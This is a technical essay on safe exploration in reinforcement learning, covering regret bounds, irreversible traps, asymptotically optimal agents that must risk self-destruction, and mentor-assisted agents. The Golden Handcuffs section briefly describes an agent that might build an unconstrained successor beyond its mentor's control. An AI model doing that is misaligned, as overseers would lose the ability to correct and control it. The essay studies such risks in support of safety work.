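Most theorems about regret avoid the problem by assuming that the agent can get from any state to any other. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, measure how hard this is with the *diameter* of an MDP:

D = max over pairs s ≠ s′ of ( min over policies π of the expected number of steps from s to s′ ).

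In other words, take the fastest policy for each pair of states, and D is the longest of these expected journeys. An MDP with a finite diameter is *communicating*. Jaksch and colleagues prove that with S states, A actions and rewards between 0 and 1, their algorithm UCRL2 has regret of at most

34 · D · S · √(A · T · log(T/δ))

with probability at least 1 − δ. They also prove that no algorithm can do much better in general, since for any algorithm some MDP of diameter D forces an expected regret of at least 0.015 · √(DSAT), provided S, A, D and T are large enough.

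The diameter appears in the bound because a bad action can take the agent somewhere from which it needs up to D steps to return. UCRL2 takes that risk deliberately. It keeps a set of all the MDPs that are plausible given its data, picks the one with the highest achievable reward, and acts as if that one were true. If it is wrong, the agent receives less reward than expected and corrects its estimate. This approach, called optimism in the face of uncertainty, is dangerous when an untried button might lead to Hell. No policy leads back from Hell, so D is infinite there and the bound gives no limit.

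The bound isn't useful for a short run even when D is finite. Suppose a simplified heating plant has 20 states, 5 actions and a diameter of 10 steps, with δ = 0.05. Regret can't exceed T, so the bound is uninformative until it falls below T, which happens at about 5.9 billion steps, or about 34,000 years at 180 seconds a step.

Later proofs give much tighter bounds. *REGAL* (2012) replaces D with a smaller quantity, the *span of the optimal bias*, which is roughly the largest difference that the starting state can make to the best policy's total reward. *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (Zamir, Zurek and Chen, 2026) gives a bound that matches the best possible worst-case regret for long runs. It also proves that an algorithm that does not know the span in advance must incur start-up regret of at least about span² · S · A. With a span of 10, this comes to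 10,000 in the small plant, ignoring constants, so the bound guarantees nothing for about the first three weeks.

These improvements still assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes. *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2025), which settles the decades-old question of the lowest regret a learner can achieve in the long run, describes this assumption, called communicating, as standard. The algorithm in *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018) handles states that the agent can't reach from where it starts, but not states that it can't leave.

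The general case is a *multichain* MDP, which may contain several regions that the agent cannot leave once it enters, some better than others. *Faster Fixed-Point Methods for Multichain MDPs* (2025) divides solving one into reaching the best region and then performing well inside it. A planner that knows all the transition probabilities can do both, but a learner in its only run may have to enter a region to find out what it is like. In an example from *Span-Based Optimal Sample Complexity for Weakly Communicating and General Average Reward MDPs* (2024), one action in a state that the agent never revisits determines all its later reward, as in Heaven or Hell.

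### Judging the agent from where it ended up

Another group of theorems allows traps but, like the theorem about expert advice, measures the agent's performance only in the situations it reached. Regret here is the sum of V*(s_t) − V^π(s_t) over the states the agent visits, where V*(s) is the best achievable value from state s and V^π(s) is the value of the agent's own policy from s, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

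In Heaven or Hell, an agent that makes the wrong choice has a regret of 1 at the first step and 0 at every later step, because every policy earns 0 in Hell. Its total regret is 1, compared with T under the usual definition, so its average regret per step approaches zero as T grows.

Jaksch and colleagues note that the two definitions of regret can differ greatly. Under the more forgiving one, an agent that considers only the next reward can have zero regret while never moving to the states where the good rewards are. The measure shows whether an agent makes the best of the states it reaches, but the owner of the plant cares mostly about which states those are.

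### An agent that must try everything

The most general version of this forgiving standard is *asymptotic optimality*, which Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter introduced. It requires only that the agent eventually do as well as possible from wherever it is. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove that, under one assumption about the environment, an agent that meets even this standard will be destroyed or incapacitated.

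The setting is much broader than an MDP. The environment can be anything whose probabilities a computer program could calculate, including one that never repeats a state or changes its rules halfway through. Let h_t be everything that has happened before step t. A policy π is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every such environment,

V*(h_t) − V^π(h_t) → 0 as t → ∞, with probability one.

The weak version requires only that the average of this gap over time goes to zero. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) constructs an agent called Inq that meets the strong version. Inq explores with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn. This probability falls towards zero, but Inq never stops exploring.

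The theorem requires the *No Heaven Assumption*: in the true environment, the agent's value does not approach its maximum of 1. The agent may receive the maximum reward infinitely often, as long as that isn't almost the only reward it receives.

Under this assumption, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent must keep trying everything. Suppose that in some situation that keeps recurring, the heating controller has opened the gas valve fully seven times and will never do so again. A second world could be identical to the real one except that the eighth opening brings the maximum reward forever. A computer program could describe this world, so the agent has to do well there too. But it never opens the valve an eighth time, so it sees and does exactly the same things as in the real world. Its value stays below 1 by some margin, while opening the valve would be worth 1. This gap never closes,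 which contradicts asymptotic optimality. The same argument works for any number in place of seven, so the agent must open the valve infinitely often. Cohen and colleagues extend this by induction to any computable sequence of actions.

Now take any event E, such as the destruction of the agent. Suppose some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which a particular course of k actions would cause E with probability at least ε. The agent carries out those k actions infinitely often, and the chance that E has still not happened after n separate attempts is at most

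(1 − ε)ⁿ,

which goes to zero. With ε = 0.001, the chance of surviving 1,000 attempts is about 37%, and the chance of surviving 10,000 is about 0.005%. So with probability one, E either happens or becomes *inaccessible*, meaning that such opportunities stop recurring. The weak version of asymptotic optimality leads to nearly the same result.

Cohen and colleagues call an agent incapacitated if it can no longer cause its own destruction. They point out that even a pen gives a person the means of self-destruction, so someone who has lost every such means has lost much ordinary ability. They make an exception for a chess program, which could never destroy itself. A heating controller seems closer to the chess program. If a mechanical cut-off prevents the controller from overheating the boiler, the event "the boiler cracks from overheating" is inaccessible from the start, and the owner has lost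 nothing useful. For narrow systems like this, the theorem is a good argument for cut-offs that the agent can't override.

The theorem also puts no time bound on the fatal experiment. Inq explores less and less over time, and the experiment might not come until long after someone would have switched the agent off, so the theorem implies nothing about a three-day run. But the guarantee of optimal behaviour has no time bound either, and an owner who relies on it has to accept the fatal experiment as well.

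### Why a Bayesian agent is not exempt

A Bayesian agent starts with a *prior*, a probability for each environment it considers possible. It updates these probabilities as it observes, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. Unlike an asymptotically optimal agent, it can decide that an experiment is not worth the risk. In the discussion of Cohen's post *Curiosity killed the cat and the asymptotically optimal*, Wei Dai asked why the theorem's lesson wasn't simply to use Bayesian agents. Cohen answered that how much such an agent explores depends entirely on its prior.

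The 2020 paper gives an example of a Bayesian agent that stops exploring. Action 0 always gives a reward of ½. Action 1 gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, and the prior assigns probability ½ to action 1 always giving 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying action 1 at the first step is worth about 0.59, compared with 0.50 for never trying it. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, the probability that it will always give 0 rises to at least 102/103. Another attempt is then worth at most about 0.46, so the agent never tries action 1 again, even if that action starts to give 1 at step 200.

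It is sensible for an agent to stop exploring if its prior is sensible. In Heaven or Hell, a Bayesian agent that assigns world A a probability of 0.99 picks action 1. Its expected regret under this prior is 0.01T, but if it is actually in world B, its regret is T.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, study AIXI, a theoretical Bayesian agent whose prior gives some probability to every computable environment. For any computable policy π, even a poor one, they construct a *dogmatic prior* that makes AIXI follow π as long as the expected value of π stays above a small threshold ε. This prior puts most of its weight on a world that behaves normally while the agent follows π but gives zero reward forever once it deviates. If ε is 0.01, that world gets about 99% of the weight, so AIXI assigns deviating an expected value below 0.01.

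While the agent obeys, the world that punishes disobedience produces exactly the same observations as the ordinary ones, so no evidence the agent sees can lower the probability it assigns to that world. Under one such prior, doing nothing is almost the best policy.

A prior can lead an agent into a real Hell as well as make it timid for fear of an imaginary one. For any AIXI agent, Leike and Hutter construct an environment in which the agent's first action leads to a reward of 0 forever and every other action leads to a reward of 1 forever. With a prior concentrated on that environment, the agent would have avoided this. They note an exception for ergodic MDPs, where mistakes can be undone. In these, a Bayesian agent that becomes ever more patient ends up behaving optimally.

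Leike and Hutter call their bad priors unnatural and hope that their results will help in the search for natural ones. They know of one serious attempt to find a natural prior. It depended on finding a stable ranking of the computing machines that could define a prior, but no such ranking exists. A designer who trusts a Bayesian agent to avoid traps is therefore trusting its prior, which the designer must choose.

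### Traps and near-traps

Vanessa Kosoy treats traps as one of the central unsolved problems in the mathematical theory of learning agents. *Posterior sampling*, a popular Bayesian method, draws an environment at random from the agent's current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were the true one, and then draws again. Kosoy points out in *Computational complexity of RL with traps* that an agent using this method is "more or less guaranteed to walk into any trap". As long as the agent gives some probability to an environment in which the trap is a good place to go, it will sooner or later draw that environment and enter the trap.

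A Bayes-optimal agent would weigh the risk properly, but its policy is very hard to find. Without traps, posterior sampling gets close to the optimum in reasonable time when the possible environments form a short list of small MDPs. Traps make the problem *NP-hard* even if the environments are deterministic, so an efficient method for solving it would also solve a large family of problems that have no known efficient method. Even getting within about 1/N of the best value is NP-hard, where N is the number of environments on the list.

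Some priors that include traps are still learnable, because the agent can study the environment safely until it knows where the traps are. Kosoy proposes an agent that starts with the actions that are safe in every environment it considers possible. The results rule out some environments, which may show that more actions are safe, and the agent can then try those and repeat the process. For example, a heating controller might not know whether its boiler fails at 85 or 95 degrees. If the metal expands differently in the two cases at 75 degrees, the controller can find out by heating the boiler to 75. If the two cases are identical below 85, it cannot learn whether 90 is safe without risking a failure, and it has the same choice as the agent with the untried button.

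Kosoy uses the term "quasi-traps" for mistakes that lose a lot of reward but can be reversed. Suppose a cracked boiler takes three weeks to replace, or 10,080 steps. In a three-day trial of 1,440 steps, a crack is as final as Hell. Over ten years, the same crack takes up about 0.6% of the run. Standard regret bounds handle such cases badly because the single worst mistake sets the diameter, even if the agent could easily avoid it. Kosoy suggests treating quasi-traps like traps, which means being optimistic about uncertainty that can be resolved with little loss and pessimistic about uncertainty that can be resolved only with a large loss. This might lead to better bounds, but so far it is a research proposal.

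### Do real designers face these cases?

Real designers know much more than the agents in these proofs. A commenter on Cohen's post objected that an agent can skip most of this exploration if it knows that the laws of physics won't change tomorrow. Cohen replied that people are only pretty sure of that, and that an agent facing more realistic kinds of uncertainty must still choose between giving up knowledge and risking destruction.

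The commenter seems right about the theorem. Its proof needs an agent that takes seriously the possibility that opening the valve an eighth time will bring endless reward, even though the first seven openings didn't. A designer can exclude that world by knowing either that the plant's rules stay fixed or that no valve setting could bring such a reward. The agent then has no reason to try everything forever. But fixed rules don't make the first opening safe. Heaven or Hell has fixed rules and only two actions, yet one attempt is enough to end the run.

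To avoid the Heaven or Hell problem, the agent needs a way to distinguish the two worlds before it acts, such as a label on the valve or a harmless experiment that gives different results in each, or it needs a safe policy that is already good enough. Believing that one world is more likely reduces the expected regret but leaves it proportional to T. For the regret bounds, the designer needs to know that the agent can undo every mistake in much less time than the run lasts. A spare boiler helps a good deal with that. A Bayesian agent needs a prior that gives real traps enough probability without treating harmless actions as likely traps.

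Rohin Shah, in the same discussion, agreed that an agent would need outside help to avoid every violation while exploring, but argued that some exploration is safe. For example, Shah often tries new foods without knowing how they will taste, but is quite confident that they aren't poisonous. An agent with a good model could likewise explore only where it is unsure of the reward but sure that nothing irreversible will happen. Careful engineers run tests much like this, and the approach works as long as the model is right about which outcomes are irreversible.

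If the model is wrong, the guarantee may be useless. Cohen and colleagues compare the assumption that mistakes are recoverable with the assumption that measurement noise follows a bell curve. An algorithm that assumes a bell curve often does only slightly worse when the assumption is false, but one that assumes recoverable mistakes may fail catastrophically. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* describes a policy that has low regret in every bandit problem, even though it picks the worse action for as long as its observations follow one particular pattern. Its regret stays low because chance soon breaks the pattern in a bandit problem, but in a deterministic environment that keeps producing the pattern, the policy picks the worse action forever.

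Much of the knowledge that makes exploration safe comes from other runs. The manufacturer knows the boiler's temperature limit partly because earlier boilers cracked, and Shah can trust the food in a shop because other people have eaten it. An agent has no such record for an action nobody has tried in a plant like this one. It can avoid the action or ask a mentor, who may know something it doesn't.

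## Proofs of safe learning with a mentor

In Heaven or Hell, a mentor who knows the right action can show it to the agent before the agent tries either one. Plaut and colleagues prove that, with a mentor's help, an agent can earn almost as much reward as the mentor over a single run, even though some mistakes are permanent and nobody resets the environment. This takes some of the mentor's time, but the share of steps on which the agent asks for help falls towards zero as the planned run gets longer.

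### Asking in unfamiliar situations

The agent describes its situation by n numbers, such as tank temperatures, so that each state is a point in n-dimensional space. A *default learner* predicts what the mentor would do, and a familiarity check decides whether to trust the prediction. At each step:

1. The agent observes the state, and the default learner proposes an action, such as lighting the boiler.
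2. The agent searches its record of past queries for states in which the mentor chose that same action, and finds the nearest one.
3. If that state is farther away than a threshold ε, or if there is none, the agent asks. It takes the mentor's action and adds the case to its record.
4. Otherwise, it takes the proposed action.

The agent looks only at past cases with the same action because a similar state in which the mentor left the boiler off is no evidence that lighting it is safe. It also asks on a small random share of steps, to train the default learner. (If such a step is a familiar one, the algorithm as written takes its own action even when the mentor has just recommended another. A practical version presumably wouldn't.)

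In one version, the default learner is a weighted vote among candidate policies. All policies start with the same weight. Each time a policy contradicts a mentor's answer on a training query, its weight shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 relative to policies that agreed. The agent never observes rewards, so it cannot discover that the mentor could do better.

The familiarity check relies on an assumption called *local generalization*. Let μ(s, a) be the probability of avoiding catastrophe at this step if the agent takes action a in state s, and let π^m(s) be the mentor's action there. For some constant L and all states s and s′,

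|μ(s, π^m(s)) − μ(s, π^m(s′))| ≤ L · ‖s − s′‖.

In other words, copying what the mentor did in a slightly different state changes the risk only slightly. Suppose the mentor is always safe, L is 0.01 per degree, and the agent at 61 degrees copies what the mentor did at 60.8. The chance of catastrophe at that step is then at most 0.2%.

A boiler that is fine at 84.9 degrees and cracks at 85.1 seems to violate this. Plaut and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which the risk of cancer jumps once a spot on an X-ray exceeds 3 mm. They reply that a good description of the situation would place 3 mm and 3.1 mm far apart. The agent doesn't need to know this description or L, only the distance to the nearest relevant query. But something still has to compute that distance, and placing 84.9 and 85.1 degrees far apart requires already knowing where the danger is.

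### Why the total has to go to zero

Most learning theory requires only that the average regret per step go to zero. Suppose an agent's chance of catastrophe is 1/√T at each step of a T-step run. In a million-step run, that is 0.1% per step, and it gets smaller for longer runs. But the expected number of catastrophes would be 1,000 if the agent could continue after each one, so it has practically no chance of finishing the run. The total chance of catastrophe over the whole run must therefore go to zero as T grows. Risk still accumulates during any run, so an agent with a longer run ahead must use a stricter threshold ε.

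The proof reaches this goal through three *reductions*, each of which turns a solution to an easier problem into a solution to a harder one.

In the easiest problem, catastrophe is impossible, and the learner sees the mentor's action after every prediction. If the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough, a good learner makes only about d · log T mistakes over T steps. Here d is the *VC dimension*, a standard measure of a class's complexity. For example, d is 1 for mentors who light the boiler below some fixed temperature. The result also requires the states to be somewhat spread out, rather than all right beside the mentor's threshold. In the first reduction, the learner sees the mentor's action on only k randomly chosen steps. These steps are a fair sample, so the learner makes about T/k times as many mistakes over the whole run as on the sample.

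The second reduction adds the possibility of catastrophe and the familiarity check. When the agent makes a mistake, it copies an action that the mentor took in a situation within distance ε of the current one, so the mistake adds at most Lε to the chance of catastrophe. The extra risk over the run is at most Lε times the number of mistakes. A smaller ε makes each mistake less dangerous, but the agent needs about 1/εⁿ queries to cover the space.

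The third reduction adds reward and leaves the algorithm unchanged. Plaut and colleagues split the agent's regret into two parts, one from taking worse actions than the mentor would have taken in the same states and the other from reaching worse states than the mentor would have reached. If δ is the bound on total extra risk, the first part is at most δ. The second is at most δT, because an agent that stops following the states the mentor would have reached can lose all the reward on the remaining steps. The sum, (T + 1)δ, grows more slowly than T only if δ goes to zero as T grows.

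The restriction to a simple class of mentors is essential. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove that without it, any algorithm whose number of queries grows more slowly than T is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. Their construction divides a range of situations into many sections, in each of which one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky. The agent can't use the mentor's answer about one section to learn anything about the others.

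With 10,000 sections, L = 1 and a run of a million steps, a wrong action causes catastrophe with an average probability of 1 in 40,000. An agent that asks the mentor 1,000 times has to guess in at least 9,000 sections and is wrong on about 450,000 steps. Its chance of surviving the run is roughly 1 in 77,000, while a mentor who knows every section never fails.

### How many questions

Plaut and colleagues choose ε = T^(−1/(n+1)). The number of queries and the regret then both grow like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), and the extra chance of catastrophe shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+2)). For a run of one million steps, without constants and logarithms, this gives:

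| Dimensions (n) | Threshold ε | Queries | Share of steps | Extra chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 32,000 | 3% | 3% |
| 2 | 0.01 | 100,000 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.03 | 178,000 | 18% | 18% |
| 10 | 0.28 | 534,000 | 53% | 53% |

At 180 seconds a step, the heating plant would take about 5.7 years to complete a million steps. Over that run, a controller with a one-dimensional state would ask its mentor about 15 questions a day. With ten dimensions, it would ask about 256 a day, on more than half of all steps, and the bound on the probability of catastrophe would be about 50%. Lowering that bound to 1% would take 100 million steps, or about 570 years, in one dimension and 10⁴⁴ steps in ten.

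The full bound also contains L, d and log T, which is about 14 for a million steps. Even if L and d are both 1, including log T raises the 3% in the first row to about 44%. Plaut and colleagues say that their algorithm is not ready for practical use, and that the bounds grow only slightly more slowly than T when n is large.

A designer can gain some safety by having the agent ask more questions. With the settings in the 2024 paper, the one-dimensional bound on catastrophe is about 1% instead of 3%, again ignoring constants, but the agent asks about 100,000 questions instead of 32,000.

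Both bounds are expectations, but the bound on catastrophe is more informative about a single run because an expected chance of catastrophe is itself a probability. If the mentor is always safe and the bound is 3%, a single run has at least about a 97% chance of avoiding catastrophe. An expected regret of 32,000 out of a million could mean that the agent loses about 3% of its reward on every run or all of it on about 3% of runs. If the mentor always earns the maximum, Markov's inequality at least limits the chance of losing half the reward or more to about 6%.

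### Other kinds of help

In Plaut and colleagues' theorem, the agent does about as well as its mentor. Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives an algorithm that can do much better than its mentor, but it assumes the agent knows that the environment is one of N MDPs with finitely many states and actions. Each MDP is paired with a hypothesis about how the mentor behaves. The agent chooses its policy by posterior sampling, but it takes an action itself only if the mentor would sometimes take that action under every hypothesis the agent hasn't ruled out. Otherwise it delegates the step to the mentor.

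This check makes posterior sampling safe under Kosoy's assumption that the mentor never takes an action that leads into a trap, because any action the mentor might take is then safe to try. The mentor must also pick the best action with at least a small probability q in every state, so that the agent doesn't dismiss that action as dangerous. For example, a cautious but mediocre operator who picks the best action one time in ten would qualify.

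If the discount factor gives the agent an effective horizon of a million steps, the bound on expected regret is about 3% of the maximum. The agent delegates about 32 times, compared with 32,000 queries in the one-dimensional case above. But the constants grow quickly with N. With ten hypotheses, five actions, q = 0.1 and ordinary mistakes that lose about ten steps' reward, the regret bound is about 140 times larger, and it guarantees nothing until the horizon reaches about 380 million steps.

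In *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* (Maillard et al., 2019), the agent instead gets help by specifying a policy and receiving *rollouts*, which are records of what happens when that policy runs. For a large class of environments with traps, regret grows like √T and the agent needs only about log T steps of rollouts. When T is a million, √T is 1,000 and log T is about 14, ignoring constant factors. But Plaut, Zhu and Russell point out that the regret and the number of rollout steps can both grow in proportion to T in the worst case, because they depend on how bad an irreversible action can be.

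A rollout also requires outcomes that an operator may be unable to provide. For example, an operator can recommend leaving a valve shut, but would need a second plant or a faithful simulator to report what happens after opening it.

Kosoy assumes a finite number of states, as do Maillard and colleagues, so an agent with a long enough run can get help in every state. Plaut and colleagues use local generalization to drop this assumption, but their agent then has to cover a space that gets much larger with each added dimension.

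### Agents that avoid the unprecedented

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, assume almost nothing about the environment except that it is on the agent's list of possible worlds, which can be infinite. The environment may depend on the whole history and never repeat a state. The agent selects worlds in order of their current probability, starting with the most probable, until their total probability exceeds β. It then picks the policy with the best worst case among them. It asks the mentor when its beliefs suggest that the mentor might do much better, or when every policy has a worst case of zero.

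The safety proof uses the idea behind Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior. For any event E that has never happened, such as a cracked boiler, we can imagine a world that is identical to the real one until E first happens and gives zero reward from then on. No evidence can distinguish the two worlds before E happens, so their relative probability doesn't change until then. If β is close enough to 1, the agent keeps the imaginary world among those it considers, and any policy that is about to cause E has a worst case of zero reward. The agent therefore does something else or asks the mentor.

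Let w be the prior probability of the imaginary world. The probability that the agent is never the first to cause E is at least

1 − (1 − β)/w.

For example, if w is one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires β = 0.99999999. The guarantee covers the agent's whole lifetime, which suits an owner who gets only one run. The designer doesn't have to describe E, but some program must be able to recognise it within the limits on computing time and memory that the designer sets through the list of worlds.

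The guarantee on performance is much weaker. The agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and almost stops asking for help, but the theorem gives no bound on how long this takes. A three-day trial could be safe only because the mentor ran the plant throughout.

### Golden handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, get a similar aversion to novelty from a simpler design and also prove how fast the agent learns. All real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior includes worlds in which the reward can drop to −L, where L is a large number that the designer picks. As good rewards accumulate, the agent becomes confident that familiar situations are safe, but it can't rule out −L in a new one, where it could lose far more than it could gain.

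Suppose the agent assigns probability p to receiving −L at every step from now on. Even if everything else goes perfectly, the value of its position is at most

(1 − p) · 1 + p · (−L) = 1 − (L + 1)p.

Whenever the best value the agent can expect is −1 or lower, it hands control to a mentor for one step and then checks again. With L = 999, it is certain to do this once p reaches 0.2%.

The agent also hands control to the mentors at random times, so that it can learn strategies that only they know. It does so at step t with probability t^(−1/3). The length of each handover grows slowly with t and is greater for agents that plan further ahead. The share of time the mentors are in control goes to zero, but slowly. Near the millionth step, it is about a fifth for an agent with a discount factor of 0.9, which hands over for about 23 steps at a time, and about 70% for an agent with a discount factor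 of 0.99, which hands over for about 230 steps.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the expected number of steps on which the agent's prospects are noticeably worse than the best mentor's grows only slightly faster than T^(2/3), which is 10,000 for a million steps. This is a forgiving measure of regret, because it compares prospects from wherever the agent has ended up. The constants depend heavily on L. With L = 999, a single term of the bound exceeds T until the run reaches about 2 × 10²⁰ steps.

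Their safety theorem is much stronger. Let K(E) be the length in bits of the shortest program that can recognise E from the history so far and the action just chosen. There is a constant C, the same for every event, such that if

L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C),

the reward-maximising part of the agent never triggers E until a mentor has done so. This is neither an expectation nor a high-probability bound. It holds on every run.

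The theorem works because the prior gives more probability to worlds with shorter programs. If a short program can recognise E, a slightly longer one can describe a world that behaves normally until E happens and then gives a reward of −L forever after. If L is large enough, even a small probability of that world makes E unacceptable to the agent. Even after a mentor causes E once by accident, the agent won't necessarily be willing to cause it. If L is 1,000 times the required value, E must have happened 36 times before the agent will trigger it on its own.

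The required L depends heavily on how simple the event is. If K(E) + C is 20 bits, L must be about a million, but at 100 bits it must be about 10³⁰. A program that recognises a cracked boiler from raw sensor readings would probably take thousands of bits. The designer can raise L, but the agent then hands over to the mentor more often, and the guarantee on its performance gets weaker.

The agent also can't tell harmless novelty from dangerous novelty. Just reaching a step number that is easy to describe, such as 2²⁰, can be enough to make it call a mentor. A Golden Handcuffs agent with a large L might have avoided the unfamiliar valve movements that worked in the Yokogawa trial. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge this drawback and note that no computer can run the agent exactly. They also warn that the agent might build a successor without the handcuffs, which a mentor could be unable to stop.

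### Learning when to stop

An expert can also help before the run starts. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) studies a policy that learns from recordings of an expert and stops when the recordings no longer give it reliable guidance. The recordings from the training environment include the expert's actions, while those from the environment where the policy will operate show only the states. The same action may have completely different effects in the two environments. For example, a self-driving car might learn from fully instrumented cars in one city and from dashcam footage, without steering data, in the city where it will drive.

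The algorithm, SeqRejectron, keeps every candidate policy that matches all the recorded actions. It chooses one to run and a few others as *validators*. The chosen policy acts until it reaches a state where some validator would act differently, and then it stops. Disagreement between policies that fit the data equally well is a sign that the data don't determine the right action.

A small group of validators is enough. Suppose we draw K validators and one rival policy at random from the same pool. By symmetry, the chance that the rival disagrees before any validator does is at most 1/(K + 1), so 99 validators miss the rival's disagreement at most 1% of the time on average. Goel and colleagues extend this argument to protect against every rival in the pool, including the expert's true policy.

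With high probability over the recordings, the chosen policy rarely stops in the training environment, and its average cost in the new environment until it stops is only slightly higher than the expert's. With n recordings from each environment and M candidate policies, both errors shrink like √(log M / n) and do not otherwise depend on the length of a run. For a million candidates and 10,000 recordings from each environment, this expression is about 0.04. The full bound on extra cost is much larger for the same numbers, at about 71% of the largest possible cost for a 95% guarantee. If the policies choose their actions at random, the number of recordings needed for some problems grows like 1/ε³, where ε is the permitted error.

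The main difficulty for an owner with one run is that someone must already have recorded an expert thousands of times in the place where the agent will operate. The policy also doesn't learn after deployment, and stopping has to be safe. A car in a blizzard can often pull over, but an agent heating a plant in winter can't safely stop unless someone takes over the heating.

Goel and colleagues therefore analyse a version in which the expert takes over and all later costs count, so a policy that hands over just before an unavoidable crash does badly. There is no general limit on how often the expert must step in. If the new environment is different enough, the policy may hand over immediately on every run.

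### What the mentor has to be like

All of these guarantees depend on the mentor. Plaut and colleagues compare the agent with the mentor, so if the mentor would crack the boiler in one year out of ten, an agent that does the same has no regret. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that if there is no mentor who is almost always safe, it may be better not to deploy the agent at all. Their mentor must also always give the same answer in the same state, which two operators on different shifts may not do, even if both are safe.

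A mentor who can run the plant safely may still be unable to judge someone else's actions. Cohen and Hutter point out that a person might not recognise a disastrous sequence of actions that is too complicated for them ever to stumble into themselves. Having the mentor choose actions is therefore safer than relying on a supervisor who only vetoes bad ones. But a mentor who takes over halfway has to deal with whatever the agent has done so far. For example, an operator who never lets a tank get above 80 degrees may not know what to do with one at 84. Ebtekar and Cohen raise this problem and leave it open.

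The mentor also has to keep answering. Queries are guaranteed to take up a smaller fraction of steps in longer runs, but that fraction need not fall during a run. The one-dimensional version of Plaut and colleagues' agent asks its random training questions on about 3% of steps throughout a run of a million steps. The models also assume that nothing changes while the agent waits for an answer. An operator who is awake can probably answer within the 180 seconds between the heating controller's actions, but a backup driver may have less than a second.

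The familiarity check needs exact distances. Plaut and colleagues compare this to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody knows how to build. They also assume that the agent observes the complete state, which the research factory's thermometers don't provide. Two situations that call for different actions may therefore look identical to the controller. It would compute a distance of zero between them and would not ask the mentor for help.

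The agent in Plaut and colleagues' proof needs many questions partly because it starts with no knowledge. It learns only by asking questions, so they have to cover the whole space. Plaut and colleagues expect that starting with a set of recorded examples could reduce the number of questions considerably. Most plants have years of such records, as well as an ordinary controller that already runs the plant safely.

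## Learning from a known safe starting point, in proofs and robot trials

If a controller already keeps a plant safe, a learning agent can start from it, try small changes, and hand back control before anything goes wrong. Most proofs about such agents use a *safe set*, a group of states the designer knows to be safe, which the agent enlarges as it learns. Such an agent would press the untried button only if it could recover from the worst outcome its evidence still allows.

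### Enlarging the safe set

*Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) gives the example of a rover on Mars. The rover starts among a few places that its designers know to be safe. The destination of each move is known in advance, but the rover has to measure the safety of each place, g(s), which must never fall below a threshold h. The designers must supply a number L, called a *Lipschitz constant*, such that g changes by at most L per metre.

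The measurements are noisy, so the algorithm averages nearby readings and computes an interval that should contain the true value. Let l(s′) be the lower end of this interval at a place s′ in the safe set. Another place s then counts as safe if

l(s′) − L · ‖s − s′‖ ≥ h.

Suppose g is the steepest slope the rover can handle minus the actual slope, so that h is zero. If this margin is at least 6 degrees at one place and changes by at most 2 degrees per metre, everything within 3 metres is safe. The rover can drive to the edge of this area, measure again, and extend it.

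The algorithm adds a place to the safe set only if the rover can also reach it and get back through other safe places. The flat floor of a crater may be safe to stand on, but the algorithm leaves it out if the rover couldn't climb back up. SafeOpt, the 2015 algorithm that started this line of work, has no such check because it is for problems where an experimenter can try any safe setting at any time, without having to travel to it.

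Murali and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, g stays at or above h for the whole run, without any resets. In tests on artificial grids and real Martian terrain data, their algorithm found nearly three times as many safe places as an earlier method and never entered an unsafe one.

### Planning a way back with an uncertain model

A drone that is still learning how it responds to its controls can't be sure of reaching any particular place, or of getting back. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, solve this harder problem in one continuous run. Their algorithm, SageDynX, learns the unknown function f* in

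x(k+1) = f*(x(k), u(k)) + η(k),

where x(k) is the state at step k, u(k) is the control and η(k) is noise. The designer knows which states and controls are allowed. The algorithm fits a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model whose error bars widen away from the data, and keeps the set F of all functions that lie within those error bars.

It then looks for a plan that meets two requirements. The plan must keep the drone within the allowed states and end in the safe set, whichever function in F is the true one and for any noise up to a fixed limit. Under at least one function in F, the plan must also take the drone through a situation where the model is still uncertain. The drone learns from its measurements if it reaches that situation, and from the error in the model's prediction along the way if it doesn't.

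After a useful measurement, the drone tries to make a new plan from wherever it is, without first finishing the old one. If it can't find a new plan, it continues with the old one, which still ends in the safe set. It therefore always has a complete way back but seldom needs to use it.

The proof requires a good deal of prior knowledge:

- The designer knows a bound B on how irregular f* can be, and a limit on the noise.
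- Some known policy can keep the drone in the starting safe set forever, whichever function in F is true.
- The drone can get from any state in the safe set to any other without leaving it.
- The model is already accurate inside the safe set.

Under these and some milder assumptions, with probability at least 1 − δ, the drone never leaves the allowed states. It also stops exploring after a limited number of rounds and ends up with a nearly optimal policy.

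This is a strong guarantee for an owner with one run, because δ bounds the chance that f* ever falls outside the error bars. As long as f* stays inside them, every step is safe, so the risk does not build up however long the run lasts.

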